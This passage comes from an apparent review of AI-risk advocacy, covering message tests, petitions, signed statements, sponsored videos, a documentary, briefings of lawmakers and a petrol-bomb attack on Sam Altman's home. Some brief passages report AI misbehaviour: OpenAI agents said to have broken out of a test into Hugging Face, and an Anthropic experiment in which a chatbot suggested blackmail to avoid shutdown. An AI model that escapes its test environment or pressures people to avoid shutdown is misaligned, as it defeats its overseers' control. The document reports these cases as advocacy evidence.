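Most of the experiments described so far compared one warning about AI with no warning. But a leaflet or a short interview has room for only one main point, so campaigners usually have to choose between topics such as extinction, jobs, children and electricity bills. People who worry about superintelligence disagree about which to pick, and since 2025 several groups have tested the options against one another.

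### Extinction or near harms

Some campaigners lead with what they fear most, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A voter who has heard only about job losses has little reason to support the worldwide halt they want.

Trippenbach and colleagues share the fear but would begin with harms that people can picture in their own lives. They argue that people act on such harms, and that the resulting pressure can produce laws that also cover larger dangers. In their example, public anger about suicides after conversations with a chatbot could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could later use the same powers on a system that might escape human control. Something similar happened when separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security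 merged into environmental policy. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan could fail, since lawmakers might settle for an age limit on chatbots and the public might then lose interest.

Critics such as Timnit Gebru think near-term harms matter more in their own right, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". These critics might use the same message as Trippenbach and colleagues, but they would not see a law on chatbots as a step towards something else.

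### Ranking 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. It wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The foundation wanted to know which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact their representative.

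Each person answered 15 questions with four messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest way to score such a test is to count how often people chose a message as the most compelling, subtract how often they chose it as the least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appears 3,540 times, and people choose it as the most compelling of the four 1,200 times and the least compelling 600 times, its score is (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.17. Scores range from −1, when everyone who sees a message chooses it as the least compelling, to 1, when everyone chooses it as the most compelling. If people chose at random, every message would score about zero.

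Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

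The method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because raters can give every message top marks. But a low rank does not show that a message has no effect. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are, and one message would come top even if none had any effect. Suppose that, compared with saying nothing, a message about jobs makes ten more people in every hundred willing to sign a petition, and a message about extinction makes six more willing. People who see the two together may pick jobs every time, which would give the extinction message a very low score even though it works.

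The Seismic Foundation could not tell these situations apart because it lacked a comparison group that saw no message. Hoes and Gilardi's study and Johanna's study of tone both included such a group, and both found that warnings about extinction raised people's sense of the risk.

The ranking also doesn't clearly separate near dangers from distant ones. Inequality and mental health are present concerns and did badly, while weapons that could kill millions did better. Wording may explain part of this. One very unpopular message, about an AI therapist that had left someone unsure what was real, pulled the average for mental health from zero to below zero. With only three messages per theme, one or two poor ones could also have lowered the average for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a tiny share of the possible messages.

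Their focus groups also raised a doubt about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### From preference to action

A trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. The British research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder. On the group's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

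Extinction came last in this trial too, which strengthens the case against leading with it. The result for jobs gives less support to the Seismic Foundation's finding. The foundation didn't test a message about the environment, so it couldn't have found that one might beat its winner. The index only compares the harms with one another and doesn't measure how many people each text moved.

The essay's author sees the same pattern outside the laboratory. The campaign group Pause AI drew about 300 people to its largest protest yet, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the townspeople had a particular building to stop, so the gap may be due as much to what the campaigners asked for as to the danger they described.

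Social Change Lab had foreseen a version of this problem. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it noted that messages that work in controlled settings might fail to mobilise anyone outside them.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on jobs, which found a gap between opinion and action even within the survey. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about automation, AI and the economy.

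Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. The other two statements lowered willingness to sign by three points or slightly more. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so when they reached the petition website.

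Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, and the statements' effects on policy views had disappeared. The statements concerned work rather than catastrophe. Donald Trump also won the American election between the two surveys, which may itself have changed people's views.

Chatbots were much better at getting people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A comparison group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in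 the second.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured whether people agreed more with the petition afterward. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

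Giving people facts about the issue was the clearest example. It was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could combine all the strategies gained 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

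These correlations are imprecise. With only 15 versions, the first result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. With only eight strategies, the range for the second is about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also won fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. None of the petitions was about superintelligence. The study undermines the assumption that the message people like best is the one that will get them to act, but it does not establish that opinions and actions are unrelated.

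The Seismic Foundation relied on that assumption twice, because it asked people which messages they found compelling but didn't measure whether their opinions changed or what they did afterward. If the findings on petitions carry over to AI, a campaign may need one message to win new supporters and another, with a specific request, to get existing supporters to act.

### Warnings by executives and a real incident

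A campaigner with a few minutes of someone's attention can talk about both near harms and catastrophe. Engagious, an American opinion-research firm, tried this in focus groups and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages win them over. Engagious ran two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

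Its successful script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with proposed regulations. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. One possible reason, based on Walster's experiments, is that conservatives did not believe the warnings went against the executives' own interests.

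For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Dangers that earlier groups had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible. Engagious had expected that talking about present problems first would earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic risks, but had not foreseen that people would also need a real example.

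The August participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. The script already included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and Engagious thought this gave people a familiar reference point, although advocates usually regard such comparisons as an obstacle. A speaker may do better to acknowledge the resemblance than to leave it unmentioned.

Participants also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The proposals included government testing, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives accepted these specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey them. Campaigners for such measures may therefore not need to persuade people that superintelligence could end humanity. This may not hold for a ban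 on superintelligence, which was not among the proposals.

Focus groups are good for finding out why a message fails, because participants explain their reactions in their own words. They are a poor guide to how many people would react the same way, because the groups are small, recruiters choose particular kinds of people, and one confident speaker can sway the rest. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" but did not publish the size of the groups or their dial scores.

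Other things besides the incident also changed between the rounds. Engagious added the remarks about science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, which people responded to much better. A stronger test would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or the story of the break-in, in an otherwise identical script.

Other evidence suggests that a danger far from people's own lives can move them if they can picture it. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against limits on state AI laws. Seventy per cent of voters thought an AI company should be liable if its system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% thought so if a system went rogue and shut down a power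 plant. These answers show whom people would blame after a disaster, not how likely they think one is. The nerve-agent story that did best in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was invented, so a real incident may help but not be essential.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A message that combines present harms and catastrophe could backfire if the larger danger made the smaller ones seem trivial. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their three experiments with news headlines, which had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. The table shows how much higher or lower people who saw headlines about existential risk rated present harms, such as bias and lost jobs, than people who saw no headlines.

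| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference after existential headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
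| Impact if they happened | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the critics predicted. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of that many tests would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the February increase was clearly more than chance, though the fall in perceived impact in May narrowly missed the threshold.

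Both sides could find something to like in the result. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said public debate should not be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the side that fears extinction, accepted the finding but objected to Hoes calling that fear "sci-fi doom".

But with ratings of this kind, people can report more worry about every risk at once, whereas the Seismic Foundation's test made them choose even if they cared about everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't distract individuals from others, but leaves open whether funding and regulators' attention get diverted. A campaigner can reasonably conclude that mentioning extinction will not make an audience stop caring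 about jobs.

### Honesty about motives

Choosing the theme that tests best also raises an ethical objection. Someone who fears extinction but talks about electricity bills is hiding their main reason for speaking. Listeners cannot judge whether the proposed law serves their purposes or the speaker's. If they find out later, they may feel used and come to distrust the critics of AI companies as much as the companies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives such listeners some grounds for suspicion when it says, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

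The allies may also want different things. People who joined a campaign to protect their jobs might oppose a halt to AI development if it caused a recession, and neighbours of a data centre might leave once the company agreed to pay for its own electricity. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* includes a warning that other people can take over the political support a broad movement gathers. Its example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect Americans from the railway companies but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. The warning was about the movement to stop AI, many of whose members openly want a treaty against advanced AI research, so a movement that is frank about extinction still faces this danger.

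Defenders of the near-harm approach reply that the harms are real and that people can care about more than one thing. They say a campaigner who starts with children's attachment to chatbots is not deceiving anyone. A parent who asks why companies cannot make a chatbot reliably safe for children has begun to learn about alignment, and may later see why the same problem matters in more powerful systems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also argues that laws against near harms often create the testing and oversight that larger dangers require, though it calls this its least proven claim.

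The reply works for speakers who believe the harm they describe is serious, support measures that would reduce it, and say what else they fear when asked, but not for speakers who consider the harm trivial. Message tests make it more tempting to feign concern, because they show which concerns persuade people most. For example, environmental harms came top in Social Change Lab's trial, so a campaigner who thinks data centres do little environmental damage might stress that damage anyway.

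Engagious's script largely avoids the problem because listeners hear about present harms, catastrophe and the proposed laws in one sitting and can reject any part. The script takes much longer to deliver than a slogan.

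## Statements, videos, films and appeals to lawmakers

Most people will never hear Soares speak or join an Engagious focus group. To reach them, campaigners have used methods that take less time or rely more on personal trust, such as statements with famous signatories, short videos, a documentary film and meetings with lawmakers.

### Four statements

A signed statement lets people judge a claim by who supports it. Someone who can't assess an argument about machine goals can still see that leading scientists take it seriously.

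On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, but no major laboratory stopped. Pranksters also signed in other people's names, including LeCun's, and the institute held back new names while it checked them. Gebru and three colleagues objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected harm that companies were already doing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, as he explained in the Time article that the Existential Risk Observatory later tested on readers.

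Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, asked for much less. In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, it called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI. The company heads risked little by signing, because the statement included no demand that anyone stop, slow down or obey a rule.

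In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the number of signatures passed 100,000. This time the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, complained that the demand was too vague for anyone to turn into policy.

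CAIS organised a statement about Anthropic on 18 November 2026, just before the company sold shares to the public. Signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The organisers also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. According to The Next Web, they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Steven Pinker signed even though he had dismissed the paperclip story as senseless, so people could evidently sign without accepting the argument about superintelligence.

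Famous signatories can get a claim into the news and make it respectable to discuss, but their signatures don't explain the reasoning behind it. A reader of the one-sentence statement from 2023 does not learn why a machine would resist shutdown, how likely extinction is or what to do about it. The signatories disagreed about the likelihood and about what to do. Someone who accepts the statement on trust also has no answer when another famous scientist, such as LeCun, rejects it.

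Signatories who reassure some readers can also make others distrust a statement because of their interests. In a draft essay on the personal site wiki.fromjason.xyz, a critic describes the involvement of AI company heads as an obvious strategy to kill freely available AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires. Andrew Ng raised a similar suspicion in 2023.

### Why people disagreed with the 2023 sentence

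The best evidence on how the public received the CAIS statement comes from *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The organisation had already found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
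|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

One answer could count towards several reasons. The 0.6% in the last row was two people, so the group numbered roughly 330, and the science-fiction row represents about ten.

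The wording of the sentence probably prompted many of the objections about priorities. CAIS mentioned pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious the danger was, and many respondents replied that AI was nowhere near as bad as nuclear war. Others named climate change. Younger people raised other priorities more often than older people (43% versus 28%). As Rethink Priorities pointed out, people who reject the comparison may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI.

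Many of those who answered "not yet" seemed to think that nobody needs to worry about extinction from AI until AI can cause it. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that everyone was still here 39 years later. Advocates would reply that preparation takes years and might come too late if it starts only when the danger is obvious, but a single-sentence statement is too short to include that argument.

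The answers also help test earlier explanations of why the argument fails to persuade people. A small minority had clearly missed a step, writing that AI does only what people program it to do or asking why nobody could just shut off the computer. Very few people mentioned films, despite the importance many writers give to *The Terminator*, though films may influence people who don't mention them. Even so, the most common objection was about priorities, and a clearer account of machine goals would not answer it.

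### Videos and paid creators

YouTube and TikTok recommend videos to people who would never search for the subject, but a campaign group's own videos may not benefit from this. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid for on another channel drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. An episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

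These figures mainly reflect audiences the creators had built over many years with other subjects. The creators don't necessarily share the sponsor's fears, either. Green told the Post that he took all the views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Some sponsored videos cover topics such as how fast AI is improving and don't mention extinction.

Several groups now pay for such work. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, an organiser describes a campaign with CAIS and other groups in which five creators drew more than 2.5 million views. The organiser concluded that the field had too few good communicators and founded the Frame Fellowship with Austin Chen to train more. Its first fellows spent eight weeks in the San Francisco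 area and had to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society.

At a Frame event, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, advised creators to drop terms such as "recursive self-improvement" because outsiders don't understand them. When he practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, he told them he was an AI researcher and thought everyone might die, and they usually wanted to hear more.

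Another speaker, Drew Spartz, runs a YouTube channel about AI dangers with more than 300,000 subscribers. One of his videos described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which came from a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached ten million views. A creator who learns from this will choose the most alarming detail, even if it is not the researchers' main finding.

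In July 2026, MIRI helped to fund a looser experiment, a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month at a rationalist conference centre in Berkeley, where they had to post a video every day or leave. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* explains that they could post about almost anything. The organisers hoped that creators would become interested in AI risk on their own and later bring it up with audiences who already trusted them.

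This happened at least once, when Avalon Warren, who had 1.3 million followers for her posts about hair and fashion, made a video about the Hugging Face break-in. But most participants never had a hit, and the bootcamp's most viewed video was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. A video about AI with over six million views corrected exaggerated claims about data centres' water use. It may have made viewers less worried about AI, since environmental harm was the concern that moved people most in Social Change Lab's trial.

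Opponents call this an artificial movement. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen complained of "unaccountable dark money". One bootcamp participant conceded that the charge fitted "the technical definition". The organisers said participants were free to argue that the danger was overblown, but the Transformer reporter watched hundreds of their videos and saw none that did. Andreessen's firm had just finished an eight-week programme for content creators, so both sides use the method. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness in AI, thinks money from both camps has polarised the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from civil rights.

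### What a minute of attention costs

Donors who pay for videos have had little way of knowing which ones are worth the money. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, proposed a measure, the number of quality-adjusted viewer minutes that a dollar buys:

views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost in dollars

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Qa is the value of the audience, which is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for influential or talented viewers. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Rob Miles. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

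Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account, which mostly shows clips from interviews about AI, is a good example because he disputed the result in public. People watched his clips for 4,150,000 minutes between 15 June and 10 September 2025. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, or 13 weeks of work at the $2,000 a week Trazzi was asking for. That is about 160 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

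Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 minutes per dollar to 16 adjusted minutes. Trazzi proposed weights of 3 for the audience, 0.45 for the quality of the explanation and 0.75 for the message, which multiply to about 1 and leave the result at about 160. By Abramovitch's estimate, good channels achieve 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10. The clips therefore rank among the good channels under Trazzi's weights but are little better than paying people to watch under Abramovitch's.

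Abramovitch based his figure on his view that short clips explain little and that TikTok users are a less valuable audience. Trazzi replied that most of his viewing time came from clips several minutes long, and that 88% of his viewers were over 25. He had given himself 0.9 for the quality of the explanation, then halved it after comparing it with other channels' scores. Neither man's figure was based on a measurement of what viewers had understood.

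Rob Miles received the highest audience weight, 12. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and essentially all of them thought of Miles first. Three said they worked in the field partly because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met nearly all of these people at San Francisco gatherings popular with the AI safety community, where people bored by the videos were unlikely to be. Surveys of LessWrong's readers are affected by the same self-selection.

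The costs and viewing times were also uncertain. Abramovitch's first figure for Trazzi's viewing time was too low by a factor of ten. Miles reported that he had received about $300,000 in grants, whereas the estimate was based on $1 million in costs. He also said the estimate left out his popular videos for another channel. He calculated that his work was at least 12 times as cost-effective as estimated.

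The formula also counts every minute equally, so an hour-long discussion watched by four million people (240 million minutes) scores higher than a two-minute introduction watched by 100 million (200 million minutes). One commenter preferred the introduction because the first minute on a subject probably teaches people more than the hundredth. Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's clips first with 217 and AI in Context second with 36.

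AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its first major video, a retelling of *AI 2027*, cost about $126,000, more than half of it for staff time. At 36 views per dollar, the video would have had about 4.5 million views. Chen had expected cheap videos to give better value and took this video as evidence against that view. But the channel's staff pointed out that one success is a poor guide to how the next video will do.

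Neither ranking measures what viewers did afterwards. A small channel called Siliconversations devoted a video to asking people to email their representatives through a ControlAI tool. The video led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. A ControlAI video with the much larger channel Rational Animations drew far more views but fewer emails. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that changing opinions and getting people to act are different tasks.

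But the emails may not have had much influence. The video had "17-second trick" in its title, and 80,000 Hours warns that politicians give form letters much less weight than messages people write themselves. It cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said a personal email or visit would help sway an undecided member, though such surveys don't measure how members later vote.

### The AI Doc

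The feature-length film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is built around a personal question. Co-director Daniel Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. According to Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review*, Roher talks first to people who fear disaster, then to optimists, and in the third part to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He asks both the fearful and the hopeful whether people should still have children. A viewer who knows nothing about AI can understand what is at stake in that question, but the question doesn't explain why an AI might be dangerous.

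*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It earned $646,020 in its first weekend and about $1.27 million in two weeks, according to The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, the two-week total would represent roughly 106,000 people, far fewer than the 1.8 million views of the SciShow episode. But cinema audiences usually watch to the end, while a YouTube view may last less than a minute.

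On Rotten Tomatoes, *The AI Doc* has favourable ratings from 89% of 53 critics and 87% of ticket buyers who left a score. These ratings don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui warned fellow AI sceptics that the film probably wouldn't change their views much. Presenting both sides may make the film easier to trust, but it also lets viewers keep the views they came with.

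The film reached Netflix by 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose co-founders appear in it, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. The announcement did not include how many had watched. The Center hoped the film would create "massive public pressure", and asked viewers to share it with five people or host a screening. Its page for the film also offers a discussion guide and invites people to join a movement with seven principles for AI. Viewers can do all of this without deciding whether superintelligence is a serious danger.

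### Briefing lawmakers

MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical research, announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development. The single stated objective of its communications strategy was to convince the major powers to shut that development down worldwide. MIRI worried that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to a useless compromise unless politicians understood the danger for themselves. It then made enlarging its communications team a major focus, and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares followed in 2025.

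ControlAI took a similar message to politicians in person. Since September 2024 its staff have met British parliamentarians one at a time, explained the risk of extinction and asked each to support a short public statement. A ControlAI campaigner argues in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that lawmakers will not act on a problem until many of them know about it and know that their colleagues do too. The first meetings are slow work, but once enough members have taken a public position, others hear about the issue from people they already trust.

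A meeting also avoids some of the problems with written texts. British lawmakers have only a few staff and no time to search through technical papers, but they can interrupt when they don't follow. The campaigner found that they were very surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI to deceive people or resist being shut down. One stopped her halfway through to ask what he should do about it, since he could "go home very aware" and still not know. After that she mentioned possible next steps much earlier. She advises campaigners to give every party the same message, because politicians talk to each other and soon notice when the story changes.

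ControlAI's statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction, so it relies on the authority of those who signed CAIS's one-sentence statement in 2023. Staffers and members of Parliament who saw a draft all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement. Extinction had ranked last in message tests by the Seismic Foundation and Social Change Lab, but those tests measured how strangers reacted to a few lines of text. A lawmaker who has just spent half an hour with a well-prepared visitor may react very differently.

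The campaign grew quickly. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, put the total at 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also credits the group with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By July the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading a push for Britain to recognise AI as a national security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

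*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concludes that funding more of this work would probably be among the best uses of money for anyone who takes extinction from AI seriously. The comparison covers how fast campaigns sign people up, but a donor would also want to know whether they lead to legislation. Friends of the Earth's campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's has not yet led to a law.

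The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. The two houses have well over 1,300 members, and fewer than one in ten had signed the statement. Those who signed had first agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues.

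Politicians may also agree with a briefing but still feel unable to act. A member of the European Parliament told Pause AI that she agreed with it but could do nothing without public support. Pause AI concluded that somebody had to show politicians that their voters cared.

### Protests and the case for a broader base

Protests against superintelligence have been small. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and 200 people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a mostly male and nearly all white crowd with signs that few passers-by would understand, such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The protesters wanted company heads to promise to pause if every other company did too. That condition is reasonable for a company that fears being overtaken, but it makes the demand hard to fit into a chant.

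The essay attributes the low turnout to habits that once made sense. For years, people who worried about superintelligence spoke mainly to researchers, executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build it. This fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. As a result, most people had never heard of them. When researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts in about 2024 what mistakes the field was making, common answers were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular.

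The essay recommends starting with jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, as Trippenbach and colleagues do, but goes further by arguing that safety advocates would have to let people with other concerns lead and give up some control over what the movement says. A coalition of this kind has begun to form. Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities in early 2026, as did labour unions and a conservative think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears, so they might settle for laws that don't address superintelligence.

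CJ the X, a video essayist who advised MIRI and taught at the July bootcamp, thinks the movement also lacks a moral argument. People on the left might respond to an attack on billionaires, and people on the right to a defence of the family, but the organisers offered neither. CJ doubted that they were "willing to let go of being right". Advocates who believe that only a halt to superintelligence will save everyone have a serious reason not to let go, because a popular movement for something else would not bring about that halt. An opera singer from the bootcamp who attended a second Stop the AI Race protest that month found it embarrassing and thought it would be easy to mock.

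### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Moreno-Gama had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server over about two years. A blog in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

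Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers". Pause AI condemned the attack and all other violence. Lehane had an obvious interest in discrediting his company's critics, but the worry is real, because a young man who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that burning down a house is the lesser evil.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the belief. Destroying one executive's house would not stop his company, let alone its rivals, and MIRI's plan depends on governments reaching an agreement, which violence would make harder. But someone who knows only the slogan may not have thought about the plan. Campaigners can reduce the risk of violence by explaining what would help and giving frightened people something lawful to do. Research on frightening messages recommends the same approach.

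Transformer also argues that the movement raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. One attack is very little evidence for this, and a larger movement would also contain more people who might turn violent. The hostility also had sources other than fear of extinction. People in AI safety condemned the attack, but many Instagram users with no apparent interest in superintelligence cheered it, and some asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Within two days, police arrested two more people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, and reportedly found no link between them and Moreno-Gama.

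## What polls show about belief and importance

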